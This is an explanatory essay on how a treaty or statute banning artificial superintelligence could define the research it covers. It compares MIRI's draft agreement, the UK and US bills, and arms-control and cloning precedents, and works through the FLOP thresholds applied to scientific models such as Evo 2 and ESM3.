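# Defining AI research in a treaty: how to write a ban on development that does not catch ordinary science

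## What a scope clause has to do, and the draft bans that exist

A scope clause sets out which activities a treaty or law covers. For a fishing agreement, a map and a list of species may be enough. The scope of a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much harder to define. The term usually means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it yet. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have written several texts that would ban its development, and some would also ban part of the research that leads to it. The drafters have to describe the banned work in advance, in words that a court or an inspector can apply, even though hospital researchers, physicists and people working on AI safety use many of the same methods.

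Dual-use research produces results that serve both a harmless purpose and the one a rule is meant to prevent. A rule about such research can be over-inclusive, catching work it was not meant to catch, or under-inclusive, missing work it was meant to stop. If a treaty forbids all research that makes AI training more efficient, a hospital team breaks it by learning to train a tumour-detection program on half as many scans. If the treaty forbids only training that uses more than a fixed amount of computing, a company can find a more efficient method, stay below the limit and legally build the kind of dangerous system the treaty was meant to prevent. Wording broad enough to stop the company tends to catch the hospital too.

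### From a treaty to a laboratory

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Typically a government signs, then confirms its signature by ratifying, and the treaty enters into force on terms set in its text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an early draft of an AI treaty in this form. Each state party "undertakes to prohibit" certain AI systems, civilian or military, and signatories still have to ratify.

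A treaty binds states, and each state has to turn its promise into rules for the people and companies under its jurisdiction. A researcher therefore meets the ban later, as a national statute, a licence condition or an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges its members to pass criminal laws for this purpose. The fullest AI draft so far, a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, works in the same way. According to MIRI's *Summary* of it, Article I would bar each state from developing artificial superintelligence and from permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to work towards it, and Article IX would have each state create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research.

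National bills are useful evidence about treaty wording because their drafters have to write down what a prosecutor would need to prove, which a diplomatic text can leave vague. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill for the UK Parliament with a treaty in mind, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". The group's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would oblige the government to seek a treaty restricting the same "precursors" to superintelligence that the bill defines for domestic use, so those definitions would probably become Britain's opening position in any talks.

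The evidence is limited, though, because the British draft leaves much of its detail to regulations that a minister would write and revise, and one country's courts would settle the doubtful cases. A treaty has no minister, so MIRI's drafters had to invent a substitute, a Coalition Technical Body that could update most definitions unless the treaty's Executive Council vetoed the change. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

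### How developers make an AI model, and why some bans reach research

A modern AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, which run to hundreds of billions or trillions in the biggest systems. In pre-training, a program works through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later training adjusts them further, for instance by rewarding helpful answers or code that runs. Engineers call the use of the trained model inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's model treaty, stresses that nobody can say with certainty from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or how it would behave in situations unlike its training. This matters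 to a treaty's drafters because people discover a system's abilities mostly by testing it after it exists.

Models improve because developers use more computing, better data or better training algorithms. Computing is the easiest of these to police because the chips are expensive and specialised. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. Algorithms are harder to police because people can send them by email.

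A fixed limit on computing alone, however, allows more capable AI systems every year because of algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same performance with less computing. In 2023, Miotti proposed addressing this through a conference of the parties that would meet at least once a year to review and lower the limit. The draft's articles define "algorithmic improvement" but do not restrict it.

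Lowering the limit understandably did not seem enough to Scher and colleagues, who chose to restrict some of the research as well. Their draft already requires monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which MIRI describes as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. That threshold could not go much lower without sending inspectors into ordinary science departments.

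Their second reason is that parties need to verify that others are obeying the treaty. Inspectors can monitor AI training only if it happens in large clusters that they can find. A technique for spreading one training run across many small, scattered sites would prevent this monitoring, even if the resulting model were no better than today's. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would undermine verification as well as research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

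### The texts so far

No treaty or national law in force bans the development of superintelligence. The only proposals are a few drafts and one public appeal.

The 2023 draft is now mainly of historical interest. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drew on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention and centered the text on a ban on AI systems above a set amount of computing. A separate paragraph would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computing they used. Miotti offered the text as a template for world leaders, and it is still only a template.

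In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed, including many researchers and public figures. The statement contains no legal wording, so its signatories did not have to agree on which research it would stop.

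MIRI's Technical Governance Team supplied such wording the following month. The MIRI draft agreement has fifteen articles. Its first text is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its revised text is in the second version of the team's research paper. The agreement would prohibit ASI and AI training above a computing limit, and it would create a category of restricted research. Some of that research would be controlled, meaning it could proceed under monitoring. The rest would be prohibited, and no member state could conduct it, assist it or permit it on its territory. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal. The United States and China would lead the coalition and bring in other countries. The agreement remains a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

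The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the UK bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's published draft would make it a crime to work intentionally towards an ASI system or to facilitate such work, and also to be reckless about the risk of doing either. Facilitating includes work to improve a precursor skill, an AI ability that the drafters treat as a sign that superintelligence is near, such as carrying out cyberattacks independently. It also includes automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI research and development with little human direction. Individuals would face up to life imprisonment, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or a tenth of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The offences would cover only activities in the UK.

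The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, brought by an individual MP without government sponsorship, and such bills very rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government declined to back it on the day Sobel presented it, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. By a week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government still held that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

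The US bill followed on 23 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had outlined it three weeks earlier in a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently forbid developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would apply to systems above a computing limit, and that companies would afterwards need a charter from the department to build or sell them. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Like its British counterpart, the bill would commit the government to pursuing international agreements.

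Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither the British nor the American bill appears to have advanced since September. The American bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

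On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. None of them prohibits AI development. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems build themselves without human control. The UK bill would outlaw something close to this as automated AI research, while the compact would respond with oversight. The government wants this agreement before it introduces AI legislation at home, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact has no treaty text yet. Krasodomski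 (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

### The case against a ban, and the reply

Opponents of these texts ask what happens if somebody else carries on. Cappelletti says one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China might continue while America slows down. Trump has made the same point more bluntly, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

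The drafters accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. A pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up. On those figures, a national ban does little by itself to prevent superintelligence, and its value lies mostly in what it might lead to. The drafters therefore insist on a global agreement with inspections. Sanders compares the task to negotiating the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

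The comparison suits chips better than it suits research, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre as they count missiles, but they cannot count ideas. MIRI concedes that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", which is why its draft relies first on controlling hardware. The limits on research are the part of the agreement that is easiest for a state to cheat on and most likely to trouble scientists who have no interest in superintelligence.

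Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also grant that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They still favour a ban because they think that AI developers are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

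Most of the disagreement is about that judgement. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who expects safety work to keep pace with capabilities, has little reason to accept limits on research. Someone can also take the danger seriously and still hold back from supporting such limits. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the problem but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

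On the lack of political will, MIRI replies that many policies looked impossible until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly made them possible. That is a fair reason to have a text ready, though we don't know whether such a moment will come.

### What a ban can attach to

Anyone who does decide to write a ban has to fasten it to something. The existing drafts use five kinds of hook.

- A ban on a result forbids a finished thing, such as a superintelligent system, however its makers arrived at it.
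- A ban on an ability forbids systems that can do some particular thing, such as break into computer networks without human help.
- A ban on an activity forbids a kind of work, such as letting AI systems run AI research, whether or not anything dangerous comes of it.
- A ban on an input forbids or rations something the work needs, usually computing.
- A ban on a purpose forbids work done with a certain aim, so that the same experiment may be lawful in one laboratory and criminal in the next.

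Every draft starts by banning the result its drafters fear, but a ban on the result alone would come too late. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and a test can only detect a superintelligence that already exists. So drafters also ban earlier steps in development, though the earlier the step, the more ordinary work the ban covers.

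ControlAI's draft UK bill uses all five hooks, although it only monitors computing and does not cap it. Unusually, it would let prosecutors use a researcher's aim to show that the work was "designed to" develop superintelligence, but would not let the researcher defend the same work by showing that it was meant to do good or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A drug-discovery team that let an AI system plan and run its own machine-learning experiments, with no person approving each stage, could not defend the work by showing that its goal was to find new drugs.

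## Deciding where research ends and development begins

Anyone writing a ban has to decide how early in the work it should start. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) describes how states have applied arms control at many points in a weapon's life, from access to the underlying technology, through development and stockpiling, to use in war. They have seldom applied it to research. The older treaties mostly start at development, which protects ordinary science but works only if people can tell when research has become development.

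### The verbs in the weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 commits each member never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons for delivering them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans almost the same activities, as well as transfer and use. Neither treaty includes research in its list of banned activities, and the chemical treaty names it among the peaceful purposes for which a country may keep toxic chemicals.

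The 1972 biological weapons treaty nearly covered research. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that a British draft of July 1969 required members "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents. An earlier British paper had suggested opening suspicious research to health authorities and, if necessary, to international investigators. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word "research". MIRI's draft agreement uses almost the same three verbs to prohibit certain AI research, so it would restrict work at an earlier stage than the 1972 treaty does.

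Leaving research out of the ban keeps a great deal of medicine legal. Vaccine makers have to study how anthrax infects people, and the convention allows them to. It also leaves room for research on weapons. President Nixon's November 1969 order ending the American germ weapons programme still allowed "research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. The conventions deal with this mainly by looking at the purpose of the work, which outsiders find hard to judge. In a 1970 study, Leitenberg concluded that one could perhaps separate offensive research from defensive, but largely by relying on what one already knew or suspected about the country's programme, and admitted that this was circular.

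The diplomats also did not settle where research ends. Leitenberg points out that no internationally accepted definition separates it from development, and the United States has treated even building and testing a single munition as permissible defence. If states may do some development as well as research, the only firm evidence of a violation is production, large quantities or a finished weapon.

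This has made accusations under the convention hard to judge. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said that Cuba had "a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Another official explained that the department said "effort" because "program" would suggest something more substantial than they had seen. The United States published no evidence, and Leitenberg asks how Cuba's alleged experiments with anthrax differed from American biodefence work, which had used anthrax since 1969. Twenty years later Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the convention. The members met to consider the charge but reached no consensus on whether it had merit, according to *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (Arms Control Law, 2022).

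The missing word explains only part of this. The convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing, even though nobody found the verbs it was breaching ambiguous. The same wording might work better in a treaty with inspectors, if the inspectors had something physical to look for. Leitenberg describes a 1993 American intelligence list of forty features, such as air filters and waste treatment, that help to tell a germ weapons plant from a drug factory. But a data centre training a dangerous AI model looks much like one training a harmless model.

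### A ban that began at the field test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 explicitly banned development and testing, so its negotiators had to think about when development starts. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if either built a nationwide missile defense, the other would build more missiles to get through it. The treaty allowed each country two small defended areas, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

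Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) set stricter limits on the kinds of defence that a country could expand quickly. Each party promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The parties could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges.

Research stayed legal, but the negotiators knew that the boundary between research and development was hard to draw, and they never agreed on a formal definition. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators in 1972 that the ban on development would begin with field testing of a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly of the parts. Soviet negotiators had implicitly accepted the same line. Even the Heritage Foundation, which argued for a much looser treaty in *U.S.-Soviet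 Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, took the testimony to mean that development begins when testing begins.

The field test was a convenient place to draw the line because other countries could see it. The treaty had no inspectors, and each country monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence equipment, which could detect a missile launch but usually not a laboratory experiment. The choice had little to do with danger, since a laser design does not become more threatening when engineers take it outdoors for a test.

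In the 1980s, Soviet leaders called for a ban on all purposeful research into space weapons. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that research was ninety per cent of developing a weapon. Within a year they had retreated from this position. Mikhail Gorbachev told visiting American senators in September 1985 that "you can't verify what's going on in the brain". He said verification became possible once the work reached models, mock-ups and contracts with defence companies. The Federation of American Scientists recorded these exchanges in *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987).

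### The 1985 reinterpretation

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a nationwide missile defence, possibly with lasers and particle beams in space. The usual reading of Article V allowed the United States to study such weapons in a laboratory but not to test them in orbit. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on a Sunday television programme that the treaty permitted the tests.

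Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the legal case in two and a half weeks. The case depended more on the meaning of "ABM system" than on the meaning of "develop". Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated that list as part of the definition. A laser is none of the three, so on his reading Article V did not apply to it.

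That left Agreed Statement D, a clause the negotiators had added to deal with new technology. Under it, the parties would discuss specific limits on any systems "based on other physical principles" that were "created in the future", and add those limits to the treaty by amendment. Supporters of the broad reading reasoned that nobody can create a weapon without developing and testing it, so the clause must permit both and restrict only deployment. The minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee argued in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the narrow reading would make the clause superfluous, because Article III already forbade the parties to deploy anything it did not expressly allow.

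The reply begins with the word "currently", which would have no obvious purpose if the list were complete. When it submitted the treaty to Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that Article II defined a system by its function and only noted what such systems consisted of at the time. Agreed Statement D also describes the future devices as "ABM systems", the term used in Article V. Its opening words tie it to Article III, under which the only systems still permitted were fixed and land-based. Countries could already develop and test those, so it is not surprising that the statement refers to creating new systems.

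Much of the negotiating record has since become public, and it supports the same reading. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the wording of Article V meant "any type of present or future components". In December the American Raymond Garthoff proposed "currently consisting of" expressly because new kinds of system might appear. Senator Pete Wilson, who had spent six hours with the secret record, disagreed. *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported his claim that the American negotiators had tried to get the narrow reading, failed, and then told the Senate they had succeeded.

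The narrow reading has much stronger evidence than the broad one, and Wilson's account is hard to reconcile with what the two governments did. Both had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, and every senior American negotiator except Paul Nitze rejected the broad one.

Reagan's administration continued to defend the broad reading but kept its tests within the narrow one, and from late 1987 Congress barred funding for tests that went further. Even so, until September 1989 the Soviet Union refused to complete a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons unless the two sides settled the dispute. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

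People drafting an AI treaty could avoid some of these problems. The ABM Treaty's rule about field testing was stated in testimony to one country's senate when it could have been in the treaty itself, and its rule about future technology depended largely on one adverb. If an AI treaty defined the systems it covered by listing neural networks and today's chips, a government could make Sofaer's argument as soon as somebody found another method.

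### Replacing a word with a measurement

Even people who accepted the narrow reading argued about particular tests. The US Defense Department justified some SDI work outside the laboratory by saying that the device involved was not a "component", or was only an "adjunct" that helped a component without replacing it. Planners also proposed to fire a space laser called Zenith Star at spacecraft so that they could say they had not tested it against a missile.

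The Federation of American Scientists proposed numerical thresholds to settle such arguments. Two governments that might never agree on whether a telescope or laser had become a component could still agree on whether its mirror was more than two metres across. In 1972 the parties had already set a similar limit for radars of three million watt-square metres, calculated by multiplying the power of the beam by the area of the antenna.

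Thresholds suited lasers because most peaceful uses of lasers in space need only a millionth or a billionth of the brightness required to shoot down missiles. Negotiators could set a limit within that gap without restricting communications satellites. An engineer could still design an experiment to fall just below the limit, but if the limit were low enough, the results would be of little use for a weapon. No one has found a similar gap for AI.

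### The cloning treaty that failed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning (producing a cloned baby). Almost all governments agreed with that aim, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, which begins with the same laboratory work. In both, scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg and let an embryo grow for a few days. In therapeutic cloning, they then take stem cells from the embryo for research or treatment and never implant it in a womb.

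One group of states wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about other human cloning. Another group, which included the United States and Costa Rica, wanted to ban all human cloning because it objected to creating embryos for research. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject. A year later it gave up on a treaty and turned to a nonbinding declaration.

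The committee approved the text in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, as the United Nations reported in *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life.

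Delegates interpreted this in different ways, according to the United Nations (2005) account of the debate. Britain voted against the declaration because "human life" could imply a total ban. South Africa abstained, calling the language deliberately ambiguous, and said therapeutic cloning was consistent with the declaration because it protected human life. Thailand thought each country should apply its own interpretation. Britain, India and South Korea all said the declaration would not change their policies. Norway opposed both kinds of cloning, and its law reflected this, but it voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus.

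So the governments agreed about the finished result but ended up with no binding rule against it, because they could not agree about research. A coalition against superintelligence could break up for the same reason. States that would readily promise not to build superintelligence may refuse to let a treaty body tell their universities which experiments they can run.

But the narrower treaty was more practical for cloning than it would be for AI. Implanting an embryo is a distinct medical act, and a ban on it would have applied before any cloned baby was born, whereas a ban on finished superintelligence would apply too late. AI negotiators might instead put the limits on research in a separate protocol, so that disagreement over them would not block the main agreement. The drawback is that states could stay out of the protocol and keep improving the methods.

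### Why AI has no prototype stage

To find out whether a new training method works, a machine-learning researcher will usually train a small model with it and measure the result. That experiment is already a training run, and it produces a working, if weak, model. If the method succeeds, colleagues can run much the same code with more chips and data. They don't need a test range, and may do the larger run in the same building a week later.

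The verbs in older arms treaties fit AI research badly. If "develop" means training a model, it covers ordinary student projects, and if it means completing a superintelligence, the ban applies too late. "Test" is worse, because a ban on testing would mostly stop people from learning that an existing model was dangerous. "Produce" and "stockpile" suit shells and canisters, which require factories and warehouses, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto another disk. "Deploy" is ambiguous, since a company can use a model for its own research without offering it to customers.

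This argument has limits. Large developers test ideas in many small runs before committing to a few very expensive ones, and it would be reasonable to call that commitment the start of development. Outsiders also have some chance of finding the data centre used for a very large run, much as satellites could find a missile range.

Engineers can also give an existing model new abilities without another large training run, either by training it a modest amount further or by connecting it to other software. Small experiments also matter more in AI than laboratory work did in missile defence. After a physicist improved a laser design, somebody still had to build a large machine and put it into orbit, but anyone who already has chips can use a more efficient training method as soon as a researcher shares it.

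### Other places to draw the line

CNAS argues that arms control needs simple, clear lines between what is permitted and what is not. Drafters who cannot draw that line at the prototype have at least four substitutes, but each is harder to apply in a laboratory than it looks on paper.

**Scale of the run.** A treaty could treat training as research up to a certain amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and as development above it. This threshold would leave most university experiments alone, but it would catch a very large model for forecasting weather or studying proteins. It would miss small experiments that make later runs more efficient. It would also miss further training that makes an existing model more dangerous, unless the parties counted all the computing that went into the model. Drafters can't choose the number as confidently as they could for lasers.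 The main advantage of a threshold is that inspectors can check it, even before the run has finished.

**Release.** Drafters could apply the ban only once a developer offers a model to outsiders. A public release is easy to detect and date. But unless the treaty also specified which kinds of model it covered, the rule would catch a doctoral student who posts a small translation model so that others can repeat the experiment, or a hospital that shares its tumour-detection program with another hospital. It would also miss a company that trained a highly capable system and used it only in-house. For people who fear that a superintelligence could escape its developers' control, this gap would defeat the purpose of the ban, because the danger would begin before the release.

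**Publication.** A rule could allow private experiments and restrict only the sharing of methods. That would slow the spread of dangerous techniques, but it would also catch conference papers, published code and safety researchers' warnings about flaws. It would not cover secret corporate and military projects. Law-abiding researchers would have a reason to publish less, so other governments would know less about their work. The ABM Treaty offers a narrower model. Its parties agreed not to give other states blueprints "specially worked out for the construction" of the restricted systems, which did not affect general physics papers. An AI equivalent might cover the full training recipe for a restricted model, but general machine learning papers often include working code, which could make them harder to exempt.

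**Handover to a product team.** This comes closest to the old idea of a device leaving the laboratory and, like the contracts Gorbachev mentioned, it may leave a paper trail. In a company with a separate research division, the rule would apply when researchers pass a speech-recognition model to the people who build telephones. It would not cover a laboratory where the same team does both jobs, a volunteer project without products, or a government programme with no plans to sell anything. A company could also avoid the rule by renaming its product team.

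Scale is the best of these for the main prohibition, because it applies before a dangerous system exists and does not depend on how a developer describes its work. Release and handover could still trigger lighter duties, such as notifying an inspector. But none of the four would reliably catch a small team that found a much more efficient way to train a model, unless the team published it. To stop that work, drafters have to restrict the research itself, as MIRI's draft does. Such a restriction is hard to verify, because inspecting what the other side's researchers are thinking is no easier now than it was in 1985.

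## Setting computing limits, and the scientific models that exceed them

If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, its drafters have to choose a number for the limit. They measure size in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ means a one followed by 24 zeros.

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for a numerical cap in the 1974 treaty that limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They would have preferred to limit what a trained AI system can do, but settled for limiting computing as a stand-in.

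Developers can usually work out in advance how much computation a training run will use. For a typical language model, they multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it learns from), and then by six, because each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A student who trains a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 1/8,000 of the lowest limit in the MIRI draft agreement, and much university work is this size.

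### The limits in the MIRI draft agreement

Under Article IV of the revised text, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run beforehand, hand over the training code and let inspectors see the data. Above 10²⁴, the draft prohibits the run. For further training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10²³. The drafters chose this lower figure because the weights of many large models are already public. Nobody can stop people using those models, but a treaty might stop them from making large changes.

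The two versions of the draft set different approval rules for the middle band. In the first, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, approval was automatic if the inspectors did not respond within 30 days, though they could ask for more time. The revised text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. A Brazilian university training a 10²³ FLOP model to recognise crop diseases would need approval from both and could use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist.

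Clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be monitored, which backs up the limit on training. The definitions in the first text, *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, measured only a cluster's speed. The revised text also counts memory, to make it harder to spread one large run over many small clusters, and requires monitoring above 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit catches some older equipment. Nvidia's A100 chip has about a third of the H100's speed, but its larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory, so a department's cluster of 17 would need monitoring even though it is only about as fast as five H100s.

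The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The largest runs have since used hundreds of times the limit without causing a catastrophe, so a critic can fairly ask why it is so low. The drafters were unsure which scale is dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case training methods improve. In 2023, Miotti chose the same figure for a ban, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP.

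### The European thresholds

The European Union's AI Act also uses computing thresholds, but it lets developers cross them if they meet certain duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or tampering.

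The lower threshold was still current in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and since August the Commission has had the power to fine providers who ignore the duties. The Commission originally proposed 10²², as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because the models it found below 10²³ came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it did not think the law should cover. MIRI's monitoring starts at 10²², the Commission's original figure.

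The European test also depends on what a model can do. Under the guidelines, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the rules because it generates neither language nor images from text. A program that only transcribes speech passes the numerical test and produces text, but the guidelines still exclude it as too narrow. Article IV of MIRI's draft has no condition about capabilities and applies to any AI training run. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers.

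Even a threshold that only triggers duties can go out of date. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the computing threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the systemic-risk threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

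### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume that they achieve half of their top speed. The largest cluster allowed outside a monitored site then delivers:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate it reaches the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 125 million seconds, or about four years. This assumes that the chips run without interruption and that nobody adds more.

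Lower-precision arithmetic shortens these times. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers can now train models with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, so their figures are 7.3 days and two years.

The counting rule uses the number of operations performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a developer who switches to 8-bit operations reaches the limit sooner without getting a larger allowance. Miotti's 2023 draft counted 32-bit operations, so its limit of 10²⁴ is not quite the same, and negotiators who copied the number without the unit could disagree by a factor of two.

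The chip limit uses another measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. A chip that doubles its speed by halving that length gets the same rating. Some newer chips process 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers. If developers can train good models with 4-bit numbers, a cluster with the same official rating as 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a year.

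Someone could also split the work across several clusters. Fifty sites with 16 chips each would need about a month if they could exchange data fast enough. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were connected.

### Scientific models above the limits

Several well-known scientific models would have needed permission under these rules, and at least two would have been illegal to train.

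| Model | Subject | Training FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Weather | about 10²² | 2 weeks | On the monitoring line |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights | Genomes | 1.0 × 10²³ | 5 months | Monitored |
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion weights | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | 2.4 years | Monitored |
| ESM3, 98 billion weights | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | Prohibited |
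| Evo 2, 40 billion weights | Genomes | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 years | Prohibited |

Most of these figures are estimates. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, which comes to roughly 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3, published that model's total. The figures for the other models come from multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. An explainer titled *Evo 2* gives 2.4 trillion tokens for the smaller version of that model and 9.3 trillion for the larger, each token being a single letter of DNA. This method is less exact for Evo 2 than for an ordinary language model because Evo 2 has a different design, but the larger version is too far over the limit for that to matter much. ESM3 is over by only 7 per cent, and its developers could have complied by training it on slightly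 less data.

The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, and its partners trained Evo 2 on 2,048 H100s, according to FMAI Hub's *Evo 2*. That is 128 times the largest cluster MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. The finished model can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, but it cannot hold a conversation or write software. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that it makes these estimates without special training for the task, including for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

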